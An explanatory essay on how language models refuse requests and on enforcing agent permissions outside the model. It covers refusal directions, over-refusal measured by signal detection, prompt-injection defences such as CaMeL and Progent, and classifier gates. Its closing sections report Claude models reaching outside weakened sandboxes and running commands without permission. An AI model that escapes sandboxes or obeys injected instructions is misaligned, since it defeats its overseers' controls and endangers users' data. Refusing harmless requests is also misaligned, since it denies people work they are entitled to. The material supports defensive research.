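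Two directions at right angles can still interact, because changing the activation along one may also change it along the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where intervening on one leaves the others unaffected. They found several, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one mechanism.

Models also decline requests for many reasons besides safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities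 formed another.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. That alone is weak evidence of similarity, because any strong enough push toward refusal makes the model refuse nearly everything, but the two rates also rose together along roughly the same path at lower strengths. The directions differed in the wording they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

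The kinds of refusal aren't fully interchangeable, though. When Joad and colleagues weakened the safety direction, safety refusals mostly stopped, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts that call for other kinds of refusal.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The other two are similar questions that the model should answer. In three models and retrained versions of each, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

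The researchers also report that 92–95% of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This adds no new evidence, because it follows from the cosines, and even two perpendicular directions would score 71%. Their probes are more informative. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

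### How many directions can serve one decision

Suppose a model refuses whenever w·v + b is above zero, where v is its activation. Steering by a positive amount m along a direction d adds m(w·d) to that sum. Half of all directions have a positive w·d, and each of them pushes the model toward refusal, whatever else it does. Even a single linear decision would therefore respond to many directions, although that wouldn't explain the independent ones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

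The 11 kinds of refusal might each combine a shared part with a part of their own:

d = k·s + √(1 − k²)·t.

Here s is a shared refusal direction and t is a direction specific to one kind, at right angles to s and to every other kind's t. The cosine between any two kinds' directions is then k². A cosine of 0.5 gives k = 0.71, so steering along any of the 11 directions would have 71% of the effect of steering along s, and a stronger push would produce the same effect. The t part would change only how the model words its refusal.

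Joad and colleagues found a structure much like this when they broke activations down with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Using only refusal-related features, they reconstructed directions close to the original 11, with average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97. The analysis covers only the token just before the reply, in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

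### Why refusals share a direction

The shared part may come from the way developers teach models to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looks at what happens when a model trains on a refusal whose first token is r. To make r more likely, the final activation before the reply should move in proportion to

w_r − Σ p_k·w_k,

where w_k is the vector that the network uses to score token k, p_k is the token's current probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If nearly every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", then w_r is the same whether the request is about weapons or fraud. Training then pushes the activations for very different requests the same way.

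Labunets uses the stable rank, roughly the number of dimensions that matter, to measure how widely such pushes spread. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 10 if they are split evenly among ten first tokens.

In OLMo-2 1B, training on refusals with more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank in earlier layers as well. It also made refusals harder to suppress by interfering with a single direction. The single refusal direction found in 2024 may therefore partly reflect repetitive training data, and developers could make refusal harder to disable by varying how refusals begin. But this evidence comes from one small model, and the changes that Labunets traced to training only partly matched its refusal directions.

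### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that refuses more harmful requests than before may have become better at recognising them, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

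The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d' measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion c measures where the threshold is, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The theory assumes that each request produces an internal score, that the scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above a threshold. The distance between the peaks is d', and c is the threshold's distance from their midpoint.

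In an invented example, a developer changes a system message and gets these results:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| After | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The threshold has dropped by 0.4, so the model misses half as many harmful requests as before but wrongly refuses twice as many harmless ones, a failure known as over-refusal. It is no better at telling the two kinds apart. A test with only harmful requests would make the model look safer because it would not measure over-refusal.

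Real system messages seem to work much like this one. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 of them on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The average c was 0.553 with instructions to answer directly and 0.302 with instructions to prioritize refusing harmful requests, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

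Average d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 for all eight types of message and was highest for messages that encouraged direct answers. More detailed instructions, with explicit conditions and a default for unclear cases, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d' (2.36 and 2.41).

The ranking of individual models is shaky because the three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests for each system message. An 8-billion-parameter model also did most of the labelling, and the final labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of a small sample. But Gupta and Tanwisuth still found a larger effect on c than on d' when they looked only at the ten open models, which answered 850 requests.

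A model's criterion may also carry over from one kind of decision to another. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether to take an action or use a tool. Models that accepted destructive actions more often also accepted slight overshoots more often on other questions, with a correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. Most were more cautious than the rule they were given. But rewording the questions so that "no" meant going ahead showed that, in four of 16 models, a preference for the word "no" explained most of this apparent caution. The criterion therefore includes any bias in a model's answers as well as its attitude to risk.

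### A blank image moves the threshold

Developers expect a system message about safety to affect refusals, but a blank white image is irrelevant to a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached such an image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about creating an online persona for a harmless prank. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 setups in total.

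The criterion changed clearly in 17 of the 22. Ten setups refused more readily with the image, and seven refused less readily. Four of the models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
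| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

In Gemma and LLaVA, the threshold shifted a lot in opposite directions, while sensitivity (d'), the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed the same. Pixtral mostly got worse at telling them apart, so threshold shifts don't explain every change. Across all 22 setups, d' showed no clear change in 11, fell in eight and rose in three. But in all 14 setups where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, they rose for both or fell for both.

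An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image. The researchers retested 15 setups that had shown a clear shift, and in 11 of them filler text of the same length didn't reproduce it. So the presence of an image seems to matter more than its content or the longer input. The effect was small in Qwen3-VL-32B (a change in c of −0.09) and unclear in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, so it may be weaker in larger or newer models.

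In 19 of the setups, the image came after the request. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the image couldn't change the activations of the request's own tokens. The criterion still moved clearly in 14 of these setups, so the image must have acted after the model had processed the request, as it prepared or wrote its reply.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the average change that the image made to the activation of the last input token in Qwen3-VL-8B. Out of 100 harmless requests, the model refused 44 without the image and 81 with it. When they added the average change to that activation without showing the image, the model refused 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. Changing a single activation therefore reproduced about half of the image's effect in this model.

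### Why near-perfect probes don't prove a switch

Other evidence makes refusal look almost binary. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the last input token whether a model would refuse. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 for Qwen3-8B. Together with the refusal and compliance basins that Finlayson and colleagues mapped, this suggests that whether a model refuses or answers is largely determined before it generates any output.

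But AUROC measures only whether refused requests score higher than answered ones. Suppose ten requests have internal scores from 1 to 10, and the model refuses those above 7. A probe that reads the score ranks all three refused requests above the other seven, so its AUROC is 1. If the threshold falls to 4, the model refuses six requests, and the AUROC is still 1. An AUROC of 1 therefore doesn't show that the threshold is fixed.

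Whether refusal looks like a switch or a threshold also depends on the test requests. If they are all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, few scores lie near the threshold, so moving it changes almost no decisions and refusal looks like a switch. Harmless requests that sound risky have scores between these two groups, so including them shows the effect of moving the threshold.

Miao and colleagues changed how often the same models refused by adding a sentence or two of distress before a request. When asked how to construct a story that resembles a deception, Llama explained it to a user who claimed to feel calm, but declined and suggested seeing a mental health professional when the user claimed to feel distressed. The share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama. The models still answered fewer than 1% of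 harmful requests.

Movement along the probe's direction can't explain most of the change in Qwen. The distress moved activations for harmless requests 0.21 standard deviations toward refusal along this direction, but when the researchers pushed them a full standard deviation the same way, refusals of harmless requests stayed at 5.7%. A direction can therefore predict refusals almost perfectly even when other factors largely determine whether the model refuses.

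The same problem occurred with the blank image. In Kimi-VL, an internal refusal signal predicted refusals of text-only requests with an AUROC of 0.94. The image raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 19 percentage points but barely changed the signal, so a developer who monitored only that signal would have missed the increase.

Refusal looks much less clear-cut in a model's output probabilities. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of a reply starting with "I can't" to predict refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. The AUROC was only 0.764, although about 88% of the model's refusals start that way. The model and requests differ from those of Miao and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

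### Recognising harm without refusing

A low d' doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to recognise harm, because d' is calculated from refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight models. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but a linear probe could still identify the harmful requests. Compliance with harmful requests rose more in versions that retained less of the harmfulness signal at the last token before the reply, with rank correlations of −0.69 to −0.93 within the eight models.

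Refusal may also depend on only part of what a model represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) took 42 pairs of matched prompts and transferred a growing number of morally relevant dimensions from one prompt's activations to the other's. The effect on the model's moral judgement rose from 0.05 with one dimension to 0.66 with 16, on the paper's scale. The effect on refusal reached 0.27 with three dimensions and then levelled off. If much of the information behind a model's moral judgement doesn't affect refusal, improving that judgement may do little to improve its refusals.

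### Setting the threshold on purpose

If refusal depends on a threshold, developers can try to set it. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain et al., 2024) added two special tokens to a model's vocabulary. In the training data, each refusal begins with a "refuse" token and every other reply begins with a "respond" token. After training, the model begins each reply with one of these tokens, and the rest of the reply usually matches it.

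The model assigns the "refuse" token a probability before it writes anything, so the harness can apply a rule such as "refuse if the probability is above 50%". Lowering the cutoff to 10% is equivalent to adding 2.2 to the log-odds of refusing. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that a developer can find a suitable cutoff with little compute, because reading the probability takes a single run of the network rather than generating a whole reply. Jain and colleagues also trained separate tokens for five categories of refusal, which a developer could use to be strict about dangerous requests and lenient about, say, incomplete ones.

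*RISA* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing models. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. For the rest, a probe reads the activation of the last prompt token, a calibration step turns the probe's output into a refusal score, and the system compares that score with preset thresholds. Each model needs its own probe because activations differ in size and layout between models.

The harness applies a chosen cutoff exactly, but the model still produces the probability or score. A statement of distress or an attached image could change that number enough to move a request across the cutoff. Jain and colleagues also warn that a "refuse" token doesn't guarantee a refusal.

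Changing the threshold also can't fix poor sensitivity. Miao and colleagues show that a uniform shift away from refusal can correct every wrongly refused harmless request without releasing a harmful one only if those harmless requests are all closer to the threshold than the refused harmful ones. When the two groups overlap, the developer has to choose which errors to accept. The model in the invented example has a d' of 2.56, so a threshold strict enough to refuse 99% of harmful requests would also refuse about 41% of harmless ones. Refusing 99% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones would require a d' of about 4.65.

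## What changes when permissions are enforced outside the model?

A blank image can shift a model's refusal threshold, but it has no effect on ordinary software that checks the model's actions before carrying them out. Such a check can make a forbidden action impossible rather than unlikely. But it works only for the actions it covers, and only as well as its rule is written. Most of the remaining failures involve actions the rule permits.

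### One forbidden deletion

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, but the agent must not delete anything in the contracts folder. The agent has a tool called delete_file. The company could try to prevent such deletions in three ways.

It could put the ban in the system message. The harness would still run any call the model generates, so the contracts are safe only as long as the model follows the rule. The agent might lose track of the rule in a long session, or an instruction planted in a document might override it. The agent might also clean up a parent folder without noticing that the contracts are inside. These failures can be rare in a well-trained model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's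 responses, the figure was 5–6%.

The company could instead leave delete_file out of the model's list of tools. The model's input would then lack a definition of the tool, so the model is unlikely to generate the call. But the agent then can't delete temporary files either, and the omission changes only the model's input. The model may still write a call to delete_file, perhaps because the name appears earlier in the conversation. If the harness still has the function and runs any well-formed call, it will delete the file. A harness can prevent this by refusing calls to tools that aren't on the list.

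The last option is to keep the tool on the list and have the harness inspect every call. If the path leads to the contracts folder, the harness returns an error instead of running the call. The contract would survive even if the model were 99% likely to write the forbidden call, and the agent could still delete temporary files. But this check covers only delete_file. An agent that can also edit files could replace a contract with an empty document. If it has a tool for running arbitrary commands, it could use a command to delete the contract, among many other things.

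Enforcing the ban at a point that every tool has to pass through is therefore safer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third mode blocks deletion whichever tool the agent uses, but the agent can still ruin a document by editing it. Read-only access prevents that too, but then the agent can't save its work in the folder.

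A check like this passes the tests of sharpness and dominance for the calls it covers, since no text in the input can change what the code does. But the check isn't a regime in the model, whose activations may be the same without it. After an error, a model still working to free up space will try other ways to do it.

### Setting a token's probability to zero

The harness can also intervene earlier, while the model is choosing its tokens. Softmax gives every token some probability, but masking changes the scores first by setting the score of each disallowed token to minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is zero, the probabilities become

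p_i = e^(u_i) / Σ e^(u_j) if token i is allowed, and p_i = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over the allowed tokens only.

Suppose the next token selects a tool, and the model gives "delete" a probability of 90%, "archive" 8% and "ask" 2%. If the harness masks "delete", the other two rise to 80% and 20%. The model will never pick "delete", at any temperature and over any number of runs. But "archive" is now ten times as likely, although the model has no new information in favor of archiving. If all the remaining options are bad, the sampling code still picks one of them.

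A mask has to keep track of the text so far. A tool's name usually takes up several tokens, and delete_file may start with the same token as a permitted tool called delete_draft. The mask must then allow the first token but block the continuation that would complete delete_file. It must also allow the word "delete" in ordinary replies, where it does no harm. Software handles this with a grammar, a formal description of the allowed calls, and recomputes the permitted tokens after each step. It also has to account for every way of splitting the forbidden name into tokens.

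A grammar can require a path to begin with "/tmp/", but it can't express a rule such as "don't delete files that someone still needs", because nothing in the call shows whether anyone needs the file. The call also looks the same whether the request came from the user or from a planted email. Free-form commands are even harder to restrict, since the mask would have to recognise every command that has the effect of deleting a file. No algorithm can do that for every possible program.

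Checking a finished call has some advantages over masking. The harness can look up the file, check all the arguments together and record the attempt. A mask stops the model from writing the call, so a developer who doesn't log the original probabilities may never learn that the model was about to make it.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses the problem that a tool call doesn't reveal who caused it. Its system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, rather than relying on a model to resist injections.

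In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The program fetches the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends the email. This model never sees the notes.
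2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, a "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the value in a fixed format. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The paper calls these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter stops it or asks the user.

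The labels follow the data through the program. If the program combines values x and y into z, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y),

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

For example, if Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes, adding an order to delete the user's calendar and replacing Bob's address with the attacker's own. The order has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything and the privileged model never reads the notes. The false address is harder to stop, because the program needs an address from the notes and the quarantined model may well return the wrong one. If the policy requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment, the interpreter uses the labels to stop the email. If the attachment is public, the email goes to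 the attacker but reveals nothing secret.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan and that the program's tool calls can't send information to anyone the policy excludes. This holds even if the quarantined model obeys every instruction it reads. A score such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% against indirect attacks applies only to the attacks in one test, whereas CaMeL's guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter and the policies are correct and that the user's request is genuine.

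CaMeL's guarantee has limits. If the program includes a branch, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", untrusted data can decide which branch runs. An injection can also make a summary false, because CaMeL restricts what the assistant does but doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. Debenedetti and colleagues also discuss side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly. For example, an outsider who sees whether the program makes a certain request may be able to infer the private value that the request depended on.

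The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with injections in some of the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also typically used a little under three times as many tokens.

The drop of seven percentage points, which seems modest in return for a guarantee, is spread unevenly across kinds of work. CaMeL has trouble when the plan depends on what the agent reads. For example, nobody can write the program for "Do everything on my to-do list" without seeing the list. In the inbox example, CaMeL could plan to draft a reply to each sender, but it couldn't book a meeting requested in an email unless the plan already allowed for that. It could, however, enforce the company's ban on sharing project details. If the release date came from a document that only employees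 may read, the policy would block any reply to an outsider that included the date.

### Programmable privileges

CaMeL replaces the usual loop in which one model reads, decides and acts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps that loop and adds a programmable check on tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. Rules have priorities in case several apply, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

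For the shared drive, a developer could allow delete_file when the path begins with the temporary folder's name and forbid it everywhere else. The developer also chooses whether Progent responds to a forbidden call by sending the model an explanation, asking a person or stopping the agent. The rules can change during a task, so an agent might lose permission to send emails after it opens a confidential file.

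Without Progent, about 40% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. With human-written rules, Progent reduced the rate to 0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. No attack in the benchmark could succeed using only permitted calls, but this result depends on the attacks as well as the rules. An attacker whose goal requires the same kind of action as the task, such as a payment to a slightly different account, may need only permitted calls.

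Shi and colleagues also had a language model write the rules from each user's request, and a few attacks then succeeded. Progent still applied every rule exactly, but the rules now depended on the model's judgement of what the task needed.

Progent also checks less than CaMeL. It can restrict emails to company addresses, but it doesn't trace where an email's contents came from, so it can't detect whether a figure was copied from a confidential file.

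### Permitted calls and wrong purposes

Real products have failed in ways that neither a deletion ban nor a list of tools would prevent. Claude Cowork can send data only to approved destinations, but an outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file could still get the agent to send private files through one of those destinations. The software had enforced its rule correctly, but the rule restricted only where data could go. Anthropic now also checks whether each request belongs to the user's session. The company concludes that approving a destination amounts to granting every function available there.

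Malicious instructions can also come through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out private credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A perfect instruction hierarchy wouldn't have helped, because the instruction came from the user and didn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. Either of two environmental controls would have stopped the leak regardless of who gave the instruction. The outgoing connection could have been blocked, or the credentials could have been kept where the agent couldn't read them.

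Someone also has to write the policy, and an overly strict one creates its own risks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic then added a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Inside it, the agent can edit files in its workspace without asking, but network access is off by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

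A sandbox is also only as strict as the component that can make exceptions to it. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a misleading prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run without it. The first version of Claude Cowork had no such program because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

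The harness can also undermine the role system. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) found that six coding harnesses could put text from a tool under a user or system role when they rebuilt a model's context. This can mislead the model and any automatic reviewer that relies on those roles. Anthropic warns of a similar problem when one agent reads an untrusted page and reports to another. The second agent may trust the report more than it would have trusted the page.

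### Gates with a threshold

Some gates outside the model are learned classifiers, so a graded judgement triggers an all-or-nothing outcome. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes one that the company introduced in June 2026. Separate AI systems examine requests to Claude Fable 5. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

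As with a refusal token, the switch is exact but depends on a threshold. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low enough to catch some harmless requests. The fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A cautious threshold catches mostly harmless users when malicious sessions are rare. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier flags 99% of those and 4% of the rest. It flags about 4.1% of all sessions, and only one in 41 of these is malicious. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model inconveniences the harmless users less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer.

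Anthropic has since changed the gate, using a new classifier when it restored access to the model after a suspension that began on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By August, Anthropic's support pages advised against using Fable models for professional biology research because the safeguards block a large share of questions that could serve either good or bad ends. A researcher developing a drug and someone planning harm may ask the same question, so the classifier can't tell them apart by content. Anthropic therefore offers a version without those safeguards to biologists it has approved, which makes access depend partly on who is asking.

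Anthropic's reported tests suggest the June classifiers were hard to defeat. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would make the safeguards irrelevant, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods entirely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

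Learned gates can also judge an agent's actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model reviews actions before they run and catches about 83% of those that go further than the user wanted. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response in Anthropic's own tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task matters because a model that only receives an error can try again.

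### What models do at a boundary

Models sometimes look for a way around a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on the data it could reach or the pages it could fetch. In other cases, it ran commands on a server it had no permission to use, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

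Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Most of these restrictions did block one route to a goal, but they failed because the model found another. In response, Anthropic closed off a whole class of routes by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

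O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied this behaviour systematically at Anthropic. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside, such as a file or a login. No task authorised the model to leave the sandbox. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test covers 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

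The results depend heavily on which behaviour one counts. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios, but they used what they found much less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's rates for using files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. The narrowest measure, which counts only use without a reasonable justification, gives rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models.

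The newer models therefore still test the boundary fairly often, but usually stop before exploiting what they find. Anthropic hasn't established why. Training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped, but compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2's output also more often includes suspicions that it is being tested, so its behaviour outside a test is harder to predict.

Written instructions helped where the software failed to block access. When the system message described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68–96%. In the newest models, they fell from 21–32% to about 2% or less, a drop of at least 2.6 in log-odds. Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and auto mode. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. If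 each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

Sandboxes also have flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used faulty settings in several sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.
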